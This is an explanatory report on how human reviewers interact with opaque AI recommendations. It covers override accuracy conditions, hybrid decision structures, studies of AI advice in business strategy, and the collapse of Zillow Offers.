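# Human review of opaque AI recommendations in decisions under uncertainty

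## How people and AI share a decision, and what a reviewer can correct

In hybrid decision-making, an AI output and a human judgement both contribute to one decision. Lenders, hospitals, courts and companies use it, most often by having an AI system make a recommendation that a person accepts or overrides. The organisation can then present that person as its safeguard against a model that nobody can fully inspect. Whether the safeguard works depends on what the person can see and how often they are right when they disagree with the system.

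SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gives banks a score that estimates a client's creditworthiness. A bank employee checks the score and grants or refuses the loan, so a person formally makes the decision. However, *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data-protection authority, reports that bank staff never contested the score in practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union concluded in December 2023 that their part in the decision was not meaningful and treated the score as a fully automated decision.

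The bank employee in this example is the reviewer, the person who sees the recommendation and makes or approves the decision. Human oversight is a person's duty and power to check, change or stop what an AI system recommends or does, and European law requires it for some uses. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation. If staff never override the score's recommendations, the bank's lending decisions will be no better or worse than those recommendations.

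Reviewers can also go wrong by overriding too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than a person. Barot found experiments showing each. In forecasting experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose human forecasts instead, although the human error rate was up to twice as high. Telling staff to be more sceptical or more trusting only swaps one kind of mistake for the other unless they can tell which recommendations are wrong.

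### Risk, uncertainty and missing feedback

A lender with records of many thousands of past loans faces risk because it knows the possible outcomes and has a fair idea of their probabilities. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the possible outcomes or their probabilities. The economist Knight (1921) drew this distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* and explained it by whether similar cases can be grouped. A lender can group similar borrowers and predict the group's default rate, even though any one default may come as a surprise. Under uncertainty, decision-makers usually can't form such a group because the situation "is in a high degree unique".

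Most strategic decisions are made under uncertainty. A strategic decision is a costly, hard-to-reverse choice about an organisation's direction, whose result arrives late or never becomes clear. For example, a company enters a given foreign market once. Its managers see the result years later, combined with the effects of competitors' actions and changes in the economy, and they never see what would have happened if the company had not entered.

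Knight also saw why a manager's track record is a weak guide here. A series of decisions reflects both the stable quality of the person's judgement and accidents that vary from one decision to the next, and he saw no way to separate them. Grouping one person's decisions helps a little, "though within narrow limits". An executive who rejects an AI system's advice and prospers has learned little about whether the rejection was wise. Even lending has a milder version of this problem, because the bank finds out whether the people it accepted repay, but not whether the people it refused would have.

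### Ways of dividing the decision

Organisations can split a decision between people and AI in several ways, and each leaves the person able to correct different things. Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compared human and AI decision-making on five factors:

- how specific the search for options is;
- how far people can interpret the process and its outcome;
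- the number of alternatives;
- the speed required;
- whether the decision can be replicated.

They used that comparison to build a framework that covers full delegation to AI, sequences in which either the AI or the human goes first, and the aggregation of human and AI decisions. Computer scientists have added an arrangement in which software selects which cases go to a person.

Under **full delegation**, the system decides and no person looks at the individual case. People can correct the system only after it has acted, by changing the model or hearing complaints.

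**AI recommends, human decides.** The loan example takes this form. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, calls it the simplest and most widely used. The survey describes the reviewer's job as a function that takes the case, the machine's prediction and whatever the human knows that the machine does not, and returns either accept or reject. After a rejection, the human's own prediction replaces the machine's.

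*Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (Okeke and Abel, 2026) reviews 62 publications on AI in organisational decisions and argues that power lies in the earlier filtering of options as well as in the final choice. An executive who receives five acquisition targets from an AI system can reject all five, but she cannot choose a sixth that the system discarded before she saw the list. Counting her overrides would not reveal the omission.

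**The human judges first and the AI second.** A manager might pick the projects that seem credible and leave a model to rank them. The model cannot recommend a project that the manager has excluded. But nobody checks the ranking unless the organisation sends it back to a person.

**Separate judgements combined by a rule.** The person and the AI answer the same question without seeing each other's answer, and a fixed rule, such as an average or a vote, produces the decision. *Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the usual split in hiring, where software screens the CVs and people interview those who pass. In an ensemble, both would assess the same candidate. The paper argues that this can help even when the AI is the less accurate of the two, provided they make different mistakes, since an overestimate by one can cancel an underestimate by the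 other. The person contributes knowledge that is hard to record as data. The organisation can also see how accurate the person and the AI are separately, which is hard once the person has seen the recommendation.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule in which a human and an AI judge a case independently, and a second human breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers applied the rule to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The researchers recombined judgements from earlier experiments, so the result does not cover how people in a real workplace would behave if they knew that somebody else would break the tie.

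**AI routes cases to people.** A lender might let software decide the clear applications and pass the doubtful ones to staff. Punzi and colleagues describe how developers train such systems. A gating function assigns each case to the machine or the human, and training seeks to minimize the total loss from the machine's errors on the cases it keeps and the human's errors on the cases it hands over. The total can also include staff time. This arrangement lets staff concentrate on hard cases, but when the software is confident and wrong, it keeps the case and no person reviews it.

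### Why reviewers often cannot see the reasons

A recommendation is opaque when the person using it cannot find out why the system made it. In a 2016 analysis of machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is trade secrecy, where a company withholds its method, for instance to protect its business. The second is the user's lack of training, because published code or a list of statistical weights does not help someone who cannot read it. The third is the model's complexity. A system may combine so many inputs in so many ways that even an engineer with full access cannot turn the calculation into a reason a person could assess.

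Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A disclosure rule can address secrecy, and courses can make up for some of the lack of training. Neither makes a very complex model understandable, so reviewers who have been trained and have the vendor's documentation may still not know why a particular applicant scored badly.

A reviewer needs to know when to distrust a recommendation. Barot (2024), in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, divides the reviewer's work into understanding an output and evaluating it. An employee reviewing a credit score needs to know the scale and its critical thresholds to understand the score. To evaluate it, the employee has to judge whether it is right for this applicant. Proposing a better score would usually mean redoing the inference that produced the first one. Suppose the applicant mentions a new and better-paid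 job. An employee who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model already had that information. The employee should raise the estimate if the model did not have it, but raising the estimate would count the job twice if it did.

Barot describes a 1999 experiment by Goodwin and Fildes in which decision-makers received statistical forecasts in a marketing task. At best they tended to ignore the reliable forecasts, and at worst they adjusted them and made them less accurate. Barot attributes this to the format, since people who could not interpret the number preferred to set it aside.

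Asking for the system's reasoning may not help a reviewer. In a 2024 study cited by Barot, Jin and colleagues tested a model on clinical cases with medical images and found that it often reached the correct diagnosis through flawed reasoning about the image. A doctor who checked that reasoning might have rejected a correct diagnosis.

Reviewers can learn about a model from its behaviour without looking inside it. Developers can supply test results, known limitations and the kinds of task on which the model does worse. In 2022, Mozannar and colleagues trained people on selected examples of a model's successes and failures, including cases where it was confident and wrong, and the participants became better at deciding when to delegate a question to it. This kind of training needs a stock of past cases with known answers, which a credit department has but a board considering a merger mostly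 lacks. The board therefore has to review an opaque recommendation without the record of past performance that usually substitutes for an explanation.

### When review beats the AI alone

For a decision with two options, such as grant or refuse, three numbers determine whether a reviewer improves on the AI system:

- *a*, the AI's accuracy, is the share of its recommendations that are right.
- *c*, the catch rate, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer replaces with the right decision.
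- *f*, the false-override rate, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision.

A final decision is right in two situations. Either the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases, or the AI was wrong and the reviewer caught it, which adds (1 − *a*)*c*. Joint accuracy is the sum:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

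This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *af*, meaning the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. More than half of their overrides must therefore be right.

A system with an accuracy of 0.90 gets 900 of 1,000 loan applications right and 100 wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.40 corrects 40 of the 100 errors. Whether the review helps or harms overall then depends on the false-override rate, the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. At a rate of 5%, the reviewer makes 45 correct decisions wrong, and joint accuracy falls to 0.895. At 3%, the reviewer makes 27 wrong, and joint accuracy rises to 0.913.

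Rearranging the condition gives *c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*), which shows how the demand on the reviewer grows as the system improves.

| AI accuracy (*a*) | *c*/*f* must exceed | With *c* = 0.40, *f* must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.044 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.021 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 0.008 |

At an accuracy of 0.98, the system makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects eight of them improves the result only if they spoil at most seven of the 980 correct recommendations. Overriding at random does harm whenever the system is right more than half the time, because it changes the same share of wrong and correct recommendations (*c* = *f*). Spot checks in which staff change a few outcomes to show independence would therefore do harm.

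The table holds the catch rate *c* fixed, which may overestimate the reviewer. *Human-AI collaboration*, by Collins, describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistance of differing quality for assessing CVs. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV, followed the recommendations blindly and ended up less accurate than recruiters with the weaker AI. If that pattern is general, *c* falls as the AI improves, while the required ratio rises.

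Data from Berger and colleagues allow a rough check of the whole condition. Across their ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, and people then switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. If nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with, these averages imply a catch rate of about 0.45 and a false-override rate of about 0.18. Their ratio is 2.5, below the 3.3 needed when the AI is 77% accurate. Joint accuracy would be about 0.74, lower than the AI's accuracy alone. The averages cover very different tasks, and in some datasets people with advice were more accurate than the AI.

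In the same figures, unaided people were at about 0.69, so the advice helped them. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone, and by this estimate the average reviewer achieved it. Synergy is harder to achieve because the human with AI must do better than either the human or the AI alone. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) cites a pooled analysis in which combinations on average fail this test. An organisation that reports only the improvement over its unaided staff has shown augmentation, but not that its reviewers make the AI safer.

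Some errors often do more harm than others, which a simple count ignores. Suppose a reviewer of the 98% accurate system has a catch rate of 0.40 and a false-override rate of 0.05. Per 1,000 cases, the reviewer would catch eight errors and introduce 49, which lowers accuracy. The review would still be worth having if each caught error were more than about six times as harmful as each introduced one. This might be true for a lender whose staff mainly stop very large loans to people who would default, while turning away some small, sound customers. This is probably the best argument for keeping a person in charge of a very accurate system, but it requires evidence of which errors the reviewer catches.

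### Errors that people and AI share

A reviewer can only catch an error they do not make themselves. If the applicant's accounts look healthy because they are fraudulent, the model and the employee may both rate the applicant as creditworthy, and the employee's agreement then adds no protection. A reviewer whose judgement matched the model's in every case would correct no errors and introduce none (*c* = 0 and *f* = 0).

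In the data from Berger and colleagues, people and the AI often erred on the same cases. The averages imply that unaided people were right in about 73% of the cases the AI got right, but in only about 57% of those it got wrong. Even a reviewer who never gave way to bad advice would therefore have missed about 43% of the AI's errors. Adding a second person did not solve the problem, because when the AI was wrong and the first human had disagreed with it, the tie-breaker sided with the first human only 47% of the time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) likewise lists correlated errors within human groups among the factors that limit combined decisions.

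The judgements of a person and a machine may still be less alike than those of two people. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and neural networks classify the same 4,800 images, some of them heavily distorted. The estimated correlation between judgements was around 0.4 for a human and a network, around 0.7 for two humans, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. The lower correlation in mixed pairs made their judgements worth combining. But the networks were image classifiers of their time, and the same gap may not exist for systems trained on human writing.

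Every quantity in this calculation has to be measured against a right answer. Medicine, child welfare and the courts often provide at least an approximate one, such as a later diagnosis, a confirmed case of harm or a missed court date, so researchers can estimate how many errors reviewers catch and how many they add. Company strategy and policy analysis rarely provide one, although leaders in these areas expect to rely on their own judgement. Researchers can still observe how people use the advice, including which options they drop, how far their conclusions move, and whether they notice that a recommendation has influenced them. Both kinds of case are needed to learn how well reviewers perform when their decisions can be checked and what review achieves when they can't.

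## Company strategy: entrepreneurs, investors and executives advised by AI

Companies seldom learn whether another strategy would have turned out better, so researchers studying AI advice on strategy use substitutes for the right answer, such as investors' ratings of a business plan, agreement with a panel of judges, or a few months of profits. Their results depend on which substitute they use. Investors rated AI-written business plans slightly above plans by entrepreneurs. But when small business owners in Kenya had to choose among an AI's suggestions and act on them, the weaker half of the owners did worse than similar owners without the AI.

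### What AI can do and what stays with people

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) divides the thinking behind strategy into three processes. Search means trying out alternatives until one is good enough. Representation means building a simple model of the company's problem and using it to work out an answer. Aggregation means combining several imperfect judgements into a better one.

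An AI system can take part in search, representation and aggregation. When a company searches for new products, the system could generate and evaluate hundreds of ideas and leave managers to choose from the best. To test representation, the researchers asked GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to analyse the business-school industry with Porter's Five Forces, a standard framework for assessing competitive pressure. They found its answer comparable to an MBA student's. For aggregation, they suggest that managers consult simulated customers or advisers.

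They also had GPT-4 argue against the plan of a business school that had received a billion dollars and wanted to focus on technology and entrepreneurship. One of its 15 objections was that a curriculum built on current trends could soon be out of date. Employees may hesitate to raise such objections with a chief executive, and skilled staff can take days to prepare them. These examples show that GPT-4 could produce usable material, but not that it improved anyone's decisions.

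*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, leaves people to frame the problem, choose the objective, judge whether a comparison with another industry is relevant, and commit the company. It predicts that organisations will delegate decisions to AI most readily under four conditions:

- they can score the decisions often and credibly;
- they can contain or reverse errors;
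- they can state what a good result is;
- they can assign responsibility.

Automatic price changes meet these conditions fairly well, but a merger meets few of them. If the prediction is right, people will keep control of the decisions whose results are hardest to measure, which are also the ones where it is hardest to tell whether human review helps.

### Business plans written and scored by AI

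Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim ran two studies that compared AI with people. They carried out the first with a European accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money, mentoring and office space. They randomly chose five accepted and five rejected applications from those for 2021 and 2022. They gave each entrepreneur's description of the problem to GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, and had it write the rest of the plan: the solution, the market and the way to reach customers.

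The researchers recruited 250 evaluators in the United States with experience investing in private companies. Each evaluator read one plan for each of the ten businesses, either the entrepreneur's version or the AI's, chosen at random. The plans carried no label, and the researchers had corrected the spelling and grammar of the entrepreneurs' versions so that evaluators would not simply reward cleaner writing.

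The table shows how far the AI's versions scored above or below the entrepreneurs' versions. The last column combines two of the study's estimates.

| Measure | All ten businesses | Rejected applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (standard deviations) | +0.14 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Would accept into the accelerator (percentage points) | +5 | +7 | +3 |
| Would like an introduction (percentage points) | +3 | +8 | −2 |
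| Stated likelihood of investing (0 to 100) | +2.6 | +5.9 | −0.8 |

The AI's advantage in the overall score came entirely from the applicants whom the accelerator had rejected. The AI's plans were better than those of the weaker entrepreneurs and about as good as those of the stronger ones.

The evaluators' ratings were somewhat informative, since they scored accepted entrepreneurs' plans 0.55 standard deviations above those of rejected entrepreneurs. But the accelerator's decision was also an opinion about an application. Nobody built the companies the AI described, so the study cannot show whether they would have made money. The AI also started from a problem an entrepreneur had already identified, and the study included no plans that an entrepreneur and the AI developed together.

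In the second study, a language model scored 138 plans from ten rounds of a start-up competition at a business school. Between three and five venture capitalists and angel investors (people who put their own money into young companies) had scored each plan, and the model used the same criteria. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' scores and accounted for about a quarter of the variation in them. The correlation was highest for a plan's financials (0.57) and team (0.46), and lowest for how innovative the idea was (0.21) and whether the product met customers' needs (0.24).

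The correlation measures the model's agreement with the judges rather than its accuracy, since the model may share their errors. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that investors could use AI for a first screening of plans, but the study does not show whether the plans that scored well became successful companies.

In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald tested language models in business simulations with uncertain and irreversible decisions. They found that the models' strategic abilities had improved impressively, but that the most advanced models had become worse at managing uncertainty. The models they tested are now several generations old.

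Some newer research still measures plans rather than businesses. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), 36 students who practised with an AI system called Vantage scored an average of 67.6% on a final business plan, compared with 60.5% for the 16 students in the control group. The difference barely reached statistical significance, and nobody knows whether the better plans would have led to better businesses.

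### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured how AI advice affected real businesses. The researchers recruited 640 owners of small and medium-sized Kenyan businesses, from fast-food restaurants to poultry farms. The median owner was 26 and had run the business for a year. The researchers randomly gave about half of the owners unlimited access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which offered three to five practical suggestions in response to each question. The others received business training guides, which only one person later mentioned when describing changes to their business. Both groups reported their revenue and profits in up to four surveys over two months.

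The researchers could not detect an average effect on revenue and profits. They had planned in advance to compare owners above and below the median in earlier performance. Among the weaker owners, those with the assistant did about 8% worse than those without it. Among the stronger owners, those with the assistant did about 15% better, but the 95% confidence interval for this estimate includes zero, so the evidence of harm to weaker owners is firmer than the evidence of benefit to stronger ones. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the trial, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a possible gain of over 15%.

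Weaker and stronger owners asked for similar help. Weaker owners sent an average of 18.6 messages and stronger owners 15.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict from an owner's questions whether the owner was a strong or weak performer, and it did no better than chance. A model that used the assistant's answers also did no better than chance.

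The difference between stronger and weaker owners lay in which of the assistant's suggestions they adopted. The average owner with the assistant received nearly 24 suggestions. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and access to the assistant raised that share by almost 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with the assistant more often described changes specific to their business, such as another power source during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

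One of the weaker owners, a milk seller, had lost some customers after a supplier's price increase led the seller to raise the retail price. The assistant suggested explaining the increase, emphasising quality, adding small free gifts, and offering smaller quantities or bulk discounts. Any of these might work for some milk sellers, but if this seller's margin had already shrunk, a discount could win back customers and still lose money.

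The assistant had no information about the business except what the owner typed, so the owner was better placed to judge which suggestions fitted. People are supposed to contribute this kind of knowledge to a hybrid decision, but the weaker owners apparently struggled to use it. The researchers had warned participants that the assistant might give incorrect or unhelpful advice and had encouraged them to think carefully about what to implement, but this general warning did not solve the problem.

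This explanation is less certain than the split in results. The researchers based it on a later analysis of what owners wrote, and they did not show directly that discounts or advertising caused the losses. They also could not calculate a catch rate, because nobody knows which of the assistant's 4,207 different suggestions would have helped which business. Some changes, such as advertising, may cost money at first and bring in customers after the two months end.

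The trial's result is unusual because weaker performers usually gained the most from AI in earlier experiments on writing, customer support and similar work. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants with less education kept part of their gain after losing access to the AI. Participants also did substantially better afterwards if they had stayed engaged with the task while using AI.

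Otis and colleagues think the amount of choice explains the difference. Earlier experiments gave people a narrow task for which the AI's output was mostly useful or mostly harmful. The Kenyan owners received a mixture of good and bad ideas about every part of their business and had to pick a few. The accelerator study fits this explanation, because the AI improved on the weaker entrepreneurs' plans and they did not have to choose anything. Managers who review strategic advice usually have to choose as the Kenyan owners did. A company that relies on their approval as a safeguard needs some evidence that they choose well.

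### Forecasts that the market can check

Stock-market reactions make it possible to evaluate acquisitions sooner than most strategic decisions. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues used these reactions to evaluate predictions about acquisitions. Machine-learning models with extensive historical data outperformed human decision-makers, which suggests that AI alone can evaluate some strategic moves better than people can. But the market's reaction reflects only investors' early estimate of a deal's value, and a deal they welcome may still fail years later. The models also had many comparable cases to learn from, and a company considering an unusual merger would not have these.

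Language models make some of the same mistakes as people when they forecast share prices. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave models past returns and price charts and asked for short-term forecasts. The models expected trends to continue, much as people do, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. This tendency was hard to remove. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. An executive who expects a rising share price to keep rising may therefore get a confident forecast from a model that makes the same error.

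Human guidance may help with other errors. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested the recommendations of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity using a simple prompt, a structured one, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models misunderstood financial concepts, carried mistakes from one step to another and relied on outdated or invented information. With suitable guidance and supervision, the models were able to outperform the market. A supervisor who knows finance can look up an outdated figure, which makes this kind of error easier to catch than a mistaken forecast.

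To test for synergy in strategy, researchers would need to have managers alone, AI alone and managers with AI assess the same ventures, then wait to see how the ventures performed. The accelerator and competition studies did not include people working with the AI. The Kenyan trial did, but it had no business run by AI alone, so it can show whether the assistant helped or harmed the owners, but not whether the owners' judgement improved on the assistant's.

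### How much a shortlist decides

Besides the early filtering of options, Okeke and Abel see dangers in other ways of sharing strategic decisions with AI. When a board uses a risk model only for advice, directors may rely heavily on the numbers while stressing that they are in control. Responsibility can become unclear when a rule combines human and AI judgements, because everyone involved can point to the balanced process if a decision goes badly. The investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures used such a rule when it gave an AI system called VITAL a formal vote on funding decisions.

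The review's strongest claim is that when AI filters the options first, human oversight may be largely an illusion unless people can see and challenge the filter. But only 27 of the 62 publications it covers are empirical. Its examples of harmful filtering come from advertising, recruitment and criminal justice, where the system selects among people, rather than from boards choosing a strategy.

The start-up competition allows a rough test of the claim. Suppose the judges had seen only the fifth of plans that the model scored highest. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.52 implies that the judges would have missed about 47% of the plans in their own top tenth. If they had seen the model's top half, they would have missed about 15%. The judges may have been wrong about some of these plans, but shortlisting can greatly affect the outcome even when the AI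 and the reviewers broadly agree. Organisers could measure the loss by sending the judges a random sample of the discarded plans.

Executives have more freedom than competition judges because they can reject every option on the list or add their own. The Kenyan trial suggests that a list can influence people without determining what they do. After accounting for each owner's questions, the researchers found that a word in the assistant's advice was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in that owner's description of business changes. But stronger and weaker owners received similar suggestions and chose differently among them.

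Neither study tests the effect of ranking, where people see every option but the AI puts one first. To measure this effect, researchers would have to randomly vary which option the AI puts first, as one experiment with policy analysts has done.

### Whether more options lead to better choices

The opposing argument is that AI gives leaders more options. Without it, a management team short of time may consider only a few familiar ones. Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-4 how a business school could survive the arrival of personalised AI teaching. Its six-point plan included partnerships with AI companies, an option the researchers thought a human planner might have missed. Okeke and Abel describe boards that use AI simulations to challenge the current strategy and require explicit reasons whenever they follow a recommendation.

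Research on analogies gives this argument some support. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports that Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared people with eight language models at finding past business cases that could help with a new problem. People often overlooked useful analogies but rarely applied a wrong one, while the models rarely missed a useful analogy but often added ones that sounded coherent and did not fit. This seems to favour having the AI propose analogies and a person select from them. However, people who avoid bad analogies when thinking for themselves may be worse at rejecting plausible ones from an AI. The weaker Kenyan owners had a similar task and seem to have done it badly.

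The same essay summarises another experiment, in which Kanis and colleagues gave some people access to a language model while they worked on a strategic problem. Those with access considered a wider range of factors but in less depth, and they became no better at predicting which actions would succeed. The researchers warn that the extra material can overload people and weaken their sense that the resulting strategy is their own.

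AI may also suggest similar options to different companies. Csaszar and colleagues expect models like those they tested to produce mostly ideas close to what was common in their training data. A manager might get a dozen ideas that seem new, while competitors who use the same model get much the same dozen. The researchers expect this to change if AI becomes much better at reasoning, since it could then find opportunities that even the best managers overlook.

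Better tools might help people choose between options as well as find them. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Kazemi and Pandey describe Aristotle, a system of several AI agents they built to help strategists develop a theory of how their company could create value. They also studied how the system affected the strategists' reasoning. A manager who has written down such a theory can check a recommendation against it, which the Kenyan owners could not do with just a list of tips.

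Even a capable manager may have little reason to intervene. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical model by Neshenko and Ryall, considers markets in which AI systems optimise within an existing view of the business, while people can still decide when that view needs to change. Managers in the model have the authority to override the AI and understand enough to use it. But while profits are high, they rationally leave the existing view alone because they gain more by continuing the current strategy, and innovation can stop.

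## Zillow Offers: pricing experts and a home-buying algorithm

Zillow, the most visited property website in the United States, started buying homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It valued homes with an algorithm, made cash offers to their owners, then repaired and resold the homes it bought. Employees known as pricing experts could adjust the algorithm's valuation before the offer went out. Zillow closed the business in November 2021, when it held thousands of homes that it expected to sell for less than they had cost. According to investors and former staff, managers had been adding several per cent to the prices that the algorithm and the experts produced.

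Zillow's filings establish the losses, but the account of how staff set prices comes largely from former employees, whom reporters and the investors' lawyers quoted anonymously. No court has tested that account at trial. Judge Thomas Zilly let most of the investors' lawsuit proceed (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022, *Order*), but at that stage he had to treat their allegations as true. Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the case (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). It did not admit wrongdoing, and a judge must still approve the settlement.

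### How Zillow arrived at an offer

Zillow started from the Zestimate, its estimate of a home's current value, which it calculated for more than 100 million homes. According to the investors, when an owner asked for an offer, Zillow sent a pricing expert, who adjusted the Zestimate and recommended a figure. Other models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow used the result to set its offer.

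In this sequence, the expert influenced only part of the price. Someone who knew the area might notice damp or a noisy road that the Zestimate had missed. But a model then forecast the resale price, and managers set the target profit.

The forecast mattered because Zillow planned to earn very little on each home. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, said in September 2021 that the company wanted to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. Zillow explained in its November 2021 shareholder letter, which WRAL TechWire quotes, that this required accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead. Zillow also said, in a statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, that the business would be consistently profitable only at scale. In 2019 its chief executive, Rich Barton, had set a target of buying and selling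 5,000 homes a month.

### From missed targets to closure

At the start of 2021 Zillow was far below that target. It had averaged 1,823 home purchases a quarter over two quarters, and its rival Opendoor was ahead. Former employees said that Zillow's models were underestimating how fast prices were rising, which would have made its offers too low to win many sellers.

On 25 February, Zillow began basing some initial offers in some markets on the Zestimate, without a pricing expert. In its press release, Zillow presented this as a sign of confidence in the algorithm. On 15 June, it announced an update that let the Zestimate react faster to market trends.

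Managers were also running a programme called Project Ketchup, named for the aim of catching up with competitors. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) describes how the programme added systematic increases, called overlays, to offers that had been based on the algorithm and the analysts' input. The investors allege that the overlays raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% across all markets between about the start of June and August. Several former employees said that Zillow was paying up to $100,000 more for a home.

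Purchases rose to an average of 7,359 a quarter. An employee in southern California quoted by Business Insider said Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted 50% to 60% (Inman, 2021). "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said. On its November earnings call, Zillow (2021) gave a much lower figure, about 10% of serious sellers. The two figures probably cover different groups of owners, so the 74% figure is weak evidence about the whole business.

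The investors say that Zillow tried to recover the extra cost by spending less on repairs. Contractors began refusing its jobs, and unrepaired homes piled up. When an employee asked about the backlog at a staff meeting in July or August, Barton replied that the plan for clearing it could involve slowing or stopping purchases, according to a former employee who attended. On 5 August Zillow told shareholders that its record purchases reflected progress in "strengthening our pricing models".

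The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), the investors' main filing, sets out how the business then unravelled in a month:

- **4 October:** analysts at RBC Capital Markets warned that Zillow seemed to have bought a meaningful number of homes around Phoenix at too high a price.
- **18 October:** Zillow said it would sign no new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, and gave the repair backlog and limited capacity as the reasons.
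- **1 November:** news outlets reported an analysis by KeyBanc Capital Markets, which found that most of the homes Zillow held were worth less than it had paid. Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 of them, for roughly $2.8 billion according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).
- **2 November:** Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers.

When it announced the closure, Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Zillow had paused new contracts but was still bound by those it had already signed, which covered 8,200 homes according to RISMedia (2021).

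Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* show that its inventory grew from $491 million to $3.76 billion in nine months, while borrowing under its credit facilities rose from $670 million to $2.67 billion. Zillow also planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce, which news reports put at between 6,400 and 8,000 people, so roughly 1,600 to 2,000 would have lost their jobs.

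### Why sellers' choices make small errors expensive

Companies that make instant offers for homes, called iBuyers, face adverse selection. Owners know their homes better than the company and can also sell through an agent. As Mind Matters (2021) explains, owners tend to accept offers that are too high and turn down offers that are too low, so the company overpays on average even if its valuations are right on average. Zhang, Lu and Gui add in *iBuyer vs Agent* that a quick sale leaves no time for a thorough inspection, so the company has to rely on what the seller reports.

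Suppose a company sets its offers to earn 2% on each home if its valuation is right. Of 300 homes, it values 100 correctly, 100 at 5% too much and 100 at 5% too little. If all owners were equally likely to accept, the errors would cancel out and the company would earn its 2%. But suppose 70% of owners accept an offer that is 5% too high, 40% accept a correct one and only 10% accept one that is 5% too low. The company then buys 120 homes: 70 at 5% too much, 40 at the right price and 10 at 5% too little. Its average overpayment is

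(70 × 5% − 10 × 5%) / 120 = 2.5%

The planned profit of 2% becomes a loss of 0.5%.

If a pricing expert corrects half of the overvaluations before the offers go out and makes no mistakes, the company returns to a profit of 0.8%. If managers instead add 6% to every offer, the middle of the range that the investors allege, more owners accept. The example assumes that 95% then accept the highest offers, 75% the middle ones and 45% the lowest. The table compares the results with and without the expert.

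| How the company sets its offers | Homes bought, of 300 | Average overpayment | Profit or loss per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 120 | 2.5% | −0.5% |
| Model and expert | 105 | 1.2% | +0.8% |
| Model plus 6% | 215 | 7.2% | −5.2% |
| Model and expert, plus 6% | 205 | 6.1% | −4.1% |

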